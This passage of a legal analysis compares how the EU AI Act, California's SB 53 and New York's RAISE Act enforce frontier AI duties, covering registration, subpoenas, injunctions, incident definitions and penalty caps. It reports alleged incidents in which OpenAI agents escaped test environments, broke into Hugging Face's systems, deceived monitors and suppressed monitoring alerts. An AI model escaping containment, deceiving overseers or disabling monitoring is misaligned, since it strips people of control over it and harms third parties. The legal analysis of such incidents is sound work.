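Section 1428 contains the RAISE Act's only outright ban on operating. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and have paid their share of the costs.

The statement itself is undemanding. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it must contain:

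- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and its New York offices;
- its significant owners;
- three contact people.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so most will have nobody to name. DIGIT can ask for further information, but the section does not mention safety.

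DIGIT enforces the ban. After giving notice and holding a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information, which confirms the figure in news reports. The act calls this a civil penalty, but it works as an administrative fine because DIGIT imposes it without first suing. A developer that disagrees can ask a New York court to review the decision. If a company files on time but does not pay its share, DIGIT can demand the unpaid amount, but the daily penalty does not apply.

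The attorney general can probably also act on a missing disclosure statement, since the act requires developers to transmit one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by Pozza, Scott and White of the law firm Wiley Rein, lists failure to file one among the violations for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. Under section 1428, DIGIT's penalty is added to any other penalty under the act, so a developer that never registered could face proceedings before DIGIT and a lawsuit at the same time.

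Section 1428 creates a registration requirement, although the legislature wrote it as a condition for operating. An authority normally decides whether to grant a licence. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, can refuse or revoke a cryptocurrency company's licence. By contrast, DIGIT has no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement, and it cannot suspend a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

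That wording might still have consequences, because a developer without a current statement is operating unlawfully, and New York's attorney general has a general power to ask a court to stop unlawful business activity. A judge could in theory order the company to stop offering its model in the state until it files a statement, but would surely order it to file first, which would take an afternoon.

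A company is more likely to fall out of compliance by accident. It must renew its statement every two years and whenever the information in it materially changes. A new investor with a 5% stake probably counts as a material change, which matters for private companies that raise money often. A company that forgets to update its statement may be operating without a "current" one, and so breaking the ban, even if its models and safeguards haven't changed. California has no comparable requirement.

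### Subpoenas and access to evidence

SB 53's savings clause and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) add the new duties to existing law without limiting existing rights or remedies. The attorneys general therefore keep their older powers, which probably matter more to them than the new penalties.

An investigative subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony that an attorney general can issue before suing. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for one, but both attorneys general can issue them under general state law. They do not need to show beforehand that a company has probably broken the law. A subpoena can require a company to hand over internal messages, test results and safety assessments that it does not publish.

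California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI.

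In his later complaint against OpenAI, Bonta described the answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of some external communications, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

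In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that answers a request for information incompletely, but an attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the judge's order. Instead of seeking such an order, Bonta sued over the underlying conduct and told the court that the full extent of the problem remained unknown.

An attorney general can also obtain evidence through pre-trial discovery once a lawsuit has begun. Both states' rules let each side demand the other's documents and inspect and test relevant things in its possession, and an attorney general could argue that this includes a model. This would be the nearest American equivalent to the Commission's power to evaluate a model, but much less convenient, because it requires a pending case in which the model's behaviour matters, and a judge can limit the testing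 to protect trade secrets. It is less clear that a subpoena before the lawsuit could require a company to let officials test a working model, since subpoenas are mainly used to obtain existing records and testimony.

### Injunctions and further penalties in California

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, restitution of money people lost, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The injunction is the important addition for frontier AI, because under SB 53 a court can only order payment.

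The word "unlawful" makes the UCL unusually broad. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that this word lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as a breach of the UCL. A violation of SB 53 could therefore count as an unlawful business practice, and a judge could order the developer to publish its framework or to follow it.

The savings clause preserves existing remedies, and the UCL is one of them. A developer would object that the legislature chose only a capped penalty for SB 53 and that a UCL case would get around this choice, but given the savings clause, the objection is not very strong. No court appears to have decided the point.

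The UCL could also let local prosecutors act on SB 53 violations, because district attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can bring their own UCL cases. SB 53 reserves only "a civil penalty described in this section" for the Attorney General, which arguably does not cover a UCL penalty or injunction. SB 53 overrides new local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a city attorney suing under the UCL would be enforcing state law. If courts accept this reading, San Francisco's city attorney could sue OpenAI over a missing framework even if the Attorney General preferred to wait.

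Bonta used the state's general powers to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent practices.

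California's attorney general is seeking relief that goes well beyond SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has asked the court to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

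The nuisance claim is the more novel of the two. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as safety, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made former sellers of lead paint pay to clean up older homes. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the concept does not fit here, because inspectors can find lead paint in particular houses, while the danger that future agents might escape from future tests is much harder to locate or remove.

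If the claim succeeds, a judge could impose safeguards that no state statute requires. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a similar request, applying for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Requiring that oversight would amount to a compulsory audit, which California and New York both left out of their frontier AI laws. It would also have a judge decide technical questions that the EU gives to a specialised office.

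### Injunctions and further penalties in New York

New York's attorney general relies mainly on section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which applies to anyone who commits repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The attorney general can issue subpoenas and ask a court for an injunction, restitution and damages. Cases can move quickly because a judge may decide them on written evidence if the important facts are not in dispute.

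"Illegality" in section 63(12) includes breaches of other statutes, so the section should work for the RAISE Act much as the UCL does for SB 53. The conduct must be repeated or persistent, which is a modest obstacle. A developer that leaves a required document unpublished for months is persisting in a violation. A single incident report filed on the fifth day instead of the third is a weaker case, although the attorney general could still sue for the RAISE Act's own penalty.

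Section 349 of New York's General Business Law prohibits deceptive business practices, and since February 2026 the attorney general can also use it against unfair and abusive ones. It allows injunctions and restitution, and a related section adds penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. It works much better against a company that makes false claims about its safety testing than against one that publishes nothing, because silence about a framework does not necessarily mislead anyone.

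Nobody has used either section to enforce the RAISE Act, because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California courts' decisions on the UCL will not bind New York courts, since the two states' laws use different language and have separate case law.

### A developer that publishes no framework

Larkfield, the fictional company from the EU example, also sells its model in the United States. Suppose its revenue and computing power make it a large frontier developer in both states, and that by March 2027 it has not published a frontier AI framework.

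| Question | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can find out? | Anyone who looks at Larkfield's website | The same |
| Who can compel documents? | The Attorney General, by subpoena | The attorney general, by subpoena; DIGIT can require further reports by making a rule |
| Who can sue for the penalty? | The Attorney General | The attorney general |
| What can a court order under the frontier AI law? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |
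| What can it order under general law? | Under the UCL, publication of a framework and further penalties | Under section 63(12), publication of a framework |

OES and DIGIT might not notice anything, because developers publish their frameworks online and neither law requires them to send the offices a copy. DIGIT could adopt a rule requiring copies.

Larkfield's missing framework is easy to see, but the attorney general must also prove that the law covers the company. If Larkfield keeps its training methods and accounts private, outsiders can only estimate whether it passed the compute and revenue thresholds. In New York, its registration helps because a company that files as a large frontier developer has more or less admitted that it is one. California has no register, so Bonta's office would probably begin by subpoenaing training records and accounts. The New York filing would also be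 useful evidence in California, because the two states use the same thresholds and DIGIT's list is public.

Larkfield could publish a framework as soon as the subpoena arrived. Neither law gives a developer a grace period to correct a violation, so Larkfield would still be liable for the months it had no framework. Publishing one would probably lower the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was, and would leave little for a court to order by injunction.

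If Larkfield still refused, either attorney general could ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant within weeks, before a trial. In California, if a public plaintiff shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. Larkfield would then have to show that publishing would cause it serious harm, which is difficult because the law lets it redact trade secrets and security details.

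The judge could order Larkfield to publish a framework that covers all ten topics, but could not easily decide how strict it should be, because both states let the developer choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards. Larkfield could comply with a framework that promises very little, which would leave the attorney general with little to enforce.

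## Which conduct can be punished

A developer can break these laws by failing to produce a document or report, by making a false statement, or by managing its model's risks badly. The laws overlap most on missing documents and least on bad risk management.

| Conduct | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document or report | Fine for breaching the duty, or for not answering an RFI | Civil penalty for a missing or incomplete document, or for an unreported incident |
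| False statement | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | Civil penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework, whoever hears it |
| Bad risk management | Fine if the provider of a systemic-risk model fails to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Civil penalty only if the developer departs from its own framework |

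### The grounds for a fine in the EU

Article 101(1), in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes a relevant provision of the Act (point a);
- fails to comply with an RFI, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (point b);
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, such as an order to restrict a model (point c);
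- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation (point d).

Point (a) is by far the broadest. For systemic-risk models it includes Article 55, which requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider with poor safeguards has therefore broken the Act itself, even if its paperwork is excellent, and the Commission can act before anyone is hurt. But the Act does not specify how low the remaining risk must be, so the Commission would have to prove that the provider's particular safeguards were inadequate.

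Under points (b) and (d), the Commission can punish obstruction. If Larkfield refuses to let evaluators test its model, the Commission can fine it for the refusal even if later tests show that the model is harmless. The Commission could not have known that the model was safe without testing it, and if a good result excused a refusal, every provider confident in its model would have a reason to refuse.

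Competition law treats obstruction the same way. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a room where inspectors had stored documents. It did not have to prove that anyone had opened the room or that E.ON had joined a cartel.

The Act is weaker on companies' public statements. Point (b) concerns information supplied to the Commission, and the Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. If a provider answered the Commission truthfully but exaggerated its safeguards in a blog post, the Commission would struggle to base a fine on the post alone, though national authorities might act under consumer protection law.

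### Intent, negligence and good faith

The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice has made this fairly easy for regulators in other fields. In *Schenker* (2013), it held that competition authorities could fine a company that had followed its lawyers' mistaken advice. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, it required intent or negligence but not proof that the company's management knew of the breach. If the Court reads Article 101 similarly, a provider could not defend itself by saying that its engineers had left a test environment insecure without telling the board.

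Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raises a related question in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want an accident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. Under Article 101, regulators clearly should look at prevention, because not wanting an accident rules out intent but not negligence. A provider that tested carefully and still missed a new capability would have a much better defence.

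California and New York have no general fault requirement. In New York, a large frontier developer is liable if it "fails to" publish or transmit a compliant document, report an incident or comply with its framework (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). California's provision is the same in this respect, and neither provision mentions intent or negligence. A company that forgets a quarterly summary has therefore violated the law, although forgetting should make the violation less severe and the penalty smaller.

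California and New York both exempt a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) page. A sincere claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon is probably not reasonable, and so not exempt, if the company has never tested it. California added the exemption late, among changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis.

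The exemption does not cover the other violations. A developer that misreads its own framework in good faith, and so fails to follow it, is still liable for the failure. If it also announced that it had complied, the exemption may cover the announcement.

Knowledge does matter for incident reports. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring may never be late. New York's reasonable-belief test makes it harder to ignore warning signs, but it does not help if nobody collects the information. In that situation, California's Attorney General would have to show that the developer didn't do the monitoring described in its framework, which must explain how the company identifies incidents.

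### What counts as a compliant document

California and New York both penalise the failure to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, so a developer can be penalised for publishing a deficient one. Non-compliant documents include a framework that omits one of the ten required topics, a large developer's transparency report that omits the results of its risk assessments, and a document with redactions that the law does not allow.

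However, California requires little of the content of developers' frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" and said developers had to state "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks, without having to meet any particular standard. On that reading, a Californian developer could write that it uses no outside assessors and still have a compliant framework. New York requires more detail, so a single vague sentence about outside assessors might be a violation there but acceptable in California.

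A developer that fails to publish a required document commits a violation even if nobody is harmed. New York's law, unlike California's SB 53, preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. That argument could lower a penalty by making the violation look less severe, but it would not excuse a failure to publish the developer's framework. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity, according to the text on AGORA.

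### Smaller frontier developers have duties but no penalty

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have reporting duties and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty provisions in both states cover only *large* frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without incurring a civil penalty under it.

This gap depends on revenue, which is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a laboratory had almost no sales in 2026 but trains a frontier model in 2027 with billions of dollars from investors. The threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so the laboratory is outside the penalty provisions for all of 2027, even if its sales pass $500 million by March. It would be a large developer only if its affiliates had enough revenue in 2026.

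California's legislature left the gap knowingly, or at least accepted it. In SB 53's findings, it refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and accepts that their models may need further legislation. That is a sensible reason for sparing a small company with an older model, but it is much less convincing for a rich laboratory at the frontier that has not started selling anything. The legislature also widened the gap by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

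By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. In the meantime, the Attorney General could try to use the UCL against a smaller developer. In the EU, Article 101 applies to providers of GPAI models whatever their revenue.

### What a company's own framework can be held to

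SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have punished bad risk management more directly by requiring developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. SB 53's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the law makes this a duty. New York dropped its proposed ban on unreasonably dangerous releases before finalizing its law. In both states, each developer now writes its own rules, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks them.

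How much the attorney general can enforce depends on how the company words its promises. If a company promises outside review before release, the attorney general needs little more than the dates of the review and the release to check whether it complied. If it promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk", the attorney general must prove that the safeguards were inappropriate, and both sides would probably call expert witnesses. The best evidence would be the company's own records, such as a warning from its safety team that managers ignored.

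A company can break even a vague framework, for example by promising appropriate safeguards and having none, or by skipping a measure that its own assessment called for. Companies accused of misleading investors often argue that a vague claim is "puffery", talk so general that nobody would rely on it. That defence should be weaker under the state laws because they do not require anyone to have relied on the framework. Companies can still protect themselves by promising less, if they accept how this looks to the public.

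A developer can also change its framework, but under both laws it must publish a materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. A company accused of breaking its framework could therefore argue that it had already changed the text internally and still had time to publish the new version. The attorney general could demand dated records of the change, and a company without them would have a weak case. Even so, outsiders might be comparing a company's conduct with an outdated document for up to a month.

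In the EU, Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and a provider cannot reduce this duty by writing a weaker framework. A vague framework may even count against the provider as a sign that it has not assessed the risks properly. Breaking a promise, even one in the Code of Practice, is not in itself a ground for a fine. The Commission must show a breach of the Act, though it can use the broken promise as evidence. Article 101 also requires it to consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount of a fine. In California and New York, breaking the promise is itself the violation, and the attorney general does not have to prove that it made the model more dangerous.

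### The Hugging Face break-in under the definitions of an incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 of the OpenAI agents being tested, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It was a serious loss of control, but it does not fit the legal definitions well.

The table applies California's definition of a critical safety incident, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and the relevant category in the Code of Practice. New York's act was not yet in effect, but its definition has the same four categories as California's (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026), so a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same questions in New York.

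| Source | Category | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, since nobody has reported a death or injury |
| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because of the scale |
| California | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, for lack of any reported injury |
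| California | Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Possibly |
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | No |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| AI Act | Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents reached personal data |
| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable |
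| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |

No public evidence shows that the attack caused enough harm to count as a catastrophic risk that came true under SB 53. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and no public estimate of the damage comes near the $1 billion in the definition. A fall in a company's share price would not count toward that figure, since SB 53 excludes lost equity value. The attack does resemble conduct the definition expressly mentions, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

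The statute refers to harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, which an ordinary reader would take to mean that the catastrophe had happened. That reading would exclude the attack, although one could argue that the attack was a smaller harm from a risk that might have turned into a catastrophe. The bill's history supports the narrow reading, because lawmakers limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removing the near misses from which a regulator could learn most.

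The best argument that the July tests produced a reportable incident is that the agents deceived the developer. The definition requires such deception, so deceiving Hugging Face would not count, and escaping from a closed environment does not necessarily deceive anyone. According to the Associated Press, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive monitors. That allegation covers OpenAI's models generally, so the state would have to show that agents in the July tests did this.

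OpenAI might argue that everything happened during an evaluation. That defense would probably fail, because the exception covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and this one tested hacking ability. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company together would be strong evidence of that.

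A later discovery may fit the definition better. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because the agents were already in use, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exception for evaluations. The state would still need to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

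OpenAI could also have violated SB 53 without having a reportable incident. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Failing to follow those policies would breach SB 53 if they are part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, and misleading the public would breach it if the statements concerned catastrophic risk.

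The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, avoid some of these difficulties. Under the UCL, the state can challenge any statement likely to deceive the public, whether or not it concerns catastrophic risk, and does not have to prove OpenAI meant to deceive. SB 53's good-faith exemption does not apply to such a claim. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Many of those cases may have been harmless, so most would probably not be reportable under SB 53.

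Under the Code of Practice, an attack on another company's systems is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and OpenAI, as a signatory, should report one within five days. Such an attack less clearly meets the Act's own definition, and only a breach of the Act can lead to a fine. OpenAI could argue that the incident was a cybersecurity breach under the Code but did not cause any of the harms in the Act.

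Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed the Commission of the attack before it became public, and that Anthropic had done the same for incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These briefings may not have counted as the report that the Act requires. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report in an earlier case, in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with the software library RubyGems.

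OpenAI has another defence, because the attack came shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). EU law prohibits retroactive penalties, so OpenAI could challenge a fine for something it did in July. The Commission would be safer pursuing a failure that continued into August, such as a missing report or an insecure test environment.

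### Does the AI Act cover models in internal testing?

California's law clearly covers models before release, and the state's incident form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Whether EU law also covers models before release is the most important dispute about the Hugging Face case, and the Commission's inquiry has made it more urgent, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October.

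The Commission says that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. It argues that some risks arise before release, so a provider that first considers them on release day is too late. Its view of the RubyGems incident seems to rest on the same position, because OpenAI could not have owed a report unless the Act applied to the models it was testing.

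The opposing argument starts from the text of the AI Act, which Gori describes as product legislation built around the moment a company places something on the market. The definition of a GPAI model leaves out research models and prototypes, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release more generally. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such models.

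The exclusion in Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as testing that a company does deliberately outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. The exception fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because, although the attack took place in the real world, OpenAI meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment. But it would be odd if a company that planned a careful real-world trial had more duties than one whose models reached the real world by accident, and this is a reason for a court to interpret the exclusion narrowly.

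The answer may depend on which model the Commission chooses. OpenAI was testing two models, only one of which was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. For a model already on the EU market, the Commission can argue that the provider's duties continue and cover the risks of the provider's own further testing. OpenAI could reply that the version under test was experimental and lacked the public version's safeguards, but it would have to explain why these differences made that version a different model.

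The Commission's case is weaker for a model that OpenAI has not released. If OpenAI releases the model later, the Commission can ask whether the company properly assessed and mitigated the risks during development. If OpenAI never releases it, the lifecycle argument has very little support in the Act's text, because there is no product for the duties to apply to. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes that the Commission has the powers it needs, but he too described restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market".

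Those powers would do little about unreleased models in any case, because an order to withdraw a model from the market has no effect if the company has not put it there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can also shut down one model and use another. He suggests clarifying which safeguards regulators can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. Such a condition would apply to the testing itself.

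### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks of its models.

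OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex confirms part of the allegation. In it, OpenAI said that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, and that this was its first launch at that level. According to Fortune, the Midas Project argued that a High rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the company or sabotaging safety research.

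OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

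The allegation is therefore serious but unproven. The two sides agree on the model's rating but disagree about how to read a condition in OpenAI's own framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading, since OpenAI could have written a clearer rule. But courts also hesitate to penalise someone under a rule that did not give fair notice of what it required, and that concern applies to the framework when a penalty depends on it. If OpenAI's reading is at least reasonable, a judge would probably be reluctant to impose more than a small penalty.

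The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and no SB 53 case over the release appears to have become public since. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. It calls for each new model to be rated from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

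In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following its new framework either. It said the safety reports for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra contained none of these ratings. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate assessment for loss of control. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and that the new framework explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements.

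This later allegation should be easier to test, since the Attorney General could find out by subpoena whether OpenAI assigned the ratings. If it never did, it probably broke its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed the framework on this point but broken SB 53, which requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments carried out under its framework and their results. The ratings very likely count as results.

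## Penalty caps and what they amount to for a large developer

The EU's maximum penalty grows with a company's turnover, while the two states' maximums grow with the number of violations. The formulas come from Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, and from the state provisions reproduced by Public.Law:

- EU: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher.
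- California: $1 million × n, where n is the number of violations.
- New York: $1 million + $3 million × (n − 1), since the first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

The two EU figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the cap is the fixed €15 million, and Article 101 has no reduced cap for small providers. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine larger than its yearly turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

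Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion last year. Its EU cap would be $600 million. One violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover. It would have to commit 600 violations in California, or 201 in New York, before the combined maximum penalties in that state reached the EU cap.

The table shows the same calculation for a developer just above the states' revenue threshold and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose audited 2025 revenue was a little over $400 billion. For simplicity, it uses an exchange rate of one euro to one dollar.

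| | Developer just above $500 million | Larkfield, $20 billion | Alphabet, about $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cap | About $15 million | $600 million | About $12 billion |
| One California violation as a share of turnover | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.00025% |
| Time the company needs to take in $1 million | About 17 hours | 26 minutes | Under 80 seconds |
| Violations in California to reach the EU cap | About 15 | 600 | About 12,000 |
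| Violations in New York to reach the EU cap | 6 | 201 | About 4,000 |

A euro has recently been worth more than a dollar, so the smallest company in the table would have turnover below €500 million, and its EU cap would be the fixed €15 million. For every company with turnover above €500 million, the EU cap equals about 11 days of turnover.

The state maximum for a single violation is low enough that a large company could profit from breaking the law. Larkfield takes in about $385 million a week. If it skipped an outside review that its framework promised and released a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would take in an extra $3.8 million. That is revenue, not profit, and the company would also have to consider its reputation, other lawsuits and the possibility that the Commission would order the model off the EU market. But a $1 million penalty, even if it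 were certain, would give the company little reason to wait.

### Whose turnover counts in the EU

Article 101 limits the fine to 3% of "their" turnover, meaning the providers', but does not specify whether this includes the rest of the corporate group. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* reads the cap as 3% of group turnover, though neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on this.

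Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of €400 million develops a model, and its group has a turnover of €50 billion. The cap is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, and €1.5 billion if the group's turnover counts.

The subsidiary can reasonably argue from the wording that only its own turnover counts. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to "providers", and a provider can be a single legal entity. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, uses the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law means an economic unit that can include a parent and its subsidiaries. In data protection law, the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* that the turnover of the whole undertaking determines the maximum fine. Courts are also cautious about interpreting penalty provisions broadly.

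The Commission would reply that fines under Article 101 must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". If only the subsidiary's turnover counted, any group could lower its maximum fine by moving its models into a company with few sales. For this reason, counting the whole group's turnover is probably the better reading, at least where the parent controls the subsidiary, but a large fine on a small subsidiary would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit. The question matters less for a company whose main business is selling access to its own models, because those sales are likely to make up most of the group's turnover.

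The state laws count affiliates' revenue only towards the $500 million threshold. Above that threshold, a developer's size does not affect the penalty cap.

The cap also depends on which year counts as the "preceding" one. In competition cases, the Commission uses the last full financial year before its decision. If it does the same here, the cap on Larkfield's March 2028 fine depends on its 2027 turnover. If that turnover had doubled to $40 billion, the cap would also have doubled, to $1.2 billion, even if most of the conduct took place when the company was smaller. A long investigation of a fast-growing developer therefore tends to raise the maximum fine.

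### What lowers an EU fine

When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. A provider that left a minor gap in its documentation and closed it within a week should pay far less than one that ignored failed safety tests for a year. Article 101 doesn't list intent, but a deliberate breach is presumably graver than a careless one.

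The length of a violation affects the fine but not the cap. Larkfield's maximum is $600 million whether it withholds a document for two months or two years, so stopping early can only reduce the fine within that limit.

The Commission must also take account of commitments it has made binding during a case and commitments in a code of practice, though Article 101 does not say that these always reduce the fine. A signatory that followed most of the Code of Practice but fell short on one measure has a good argument for a reduction. If a signatory ignored the Code, its argument is poor, and the Commission might even treat the broken promise as a sign that it knew what it should have done. Meta refused to sign, so it cannot claim credit for commitments under the Code, but the Commission should not fine it more heavily for refusing, because the Code is voluntary.

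An actual fine is hard to predict from these factors. Under its 2006 guidelines for competition fines, the Commission starts by multiplying a share of the company's sales of the affected product by the number of years the infringement lasted. It does not appear to have published a similar method for GPAI models, so outsiders can calculate only the maximum fine.

Article 101 also leaves open whether one cap covers several infringements. Competition law applies its ceiling to each infringement separately. If the Commission took this approach to Larkfield's incomplete answer and its failure to add safeguards, the combined maximum would be $1.2 billion. Larkfield would argue that both were part of one dispute about one model. The Commission would still have to keep the total proportionate.

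### What counts as one violation

In California and New York, the total penalty depends most on the number of violations, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a rule for counting them. The best-known recent California precedent, from consumer protection law, shows how much the count can raise the total even when the cap per violation is very low.

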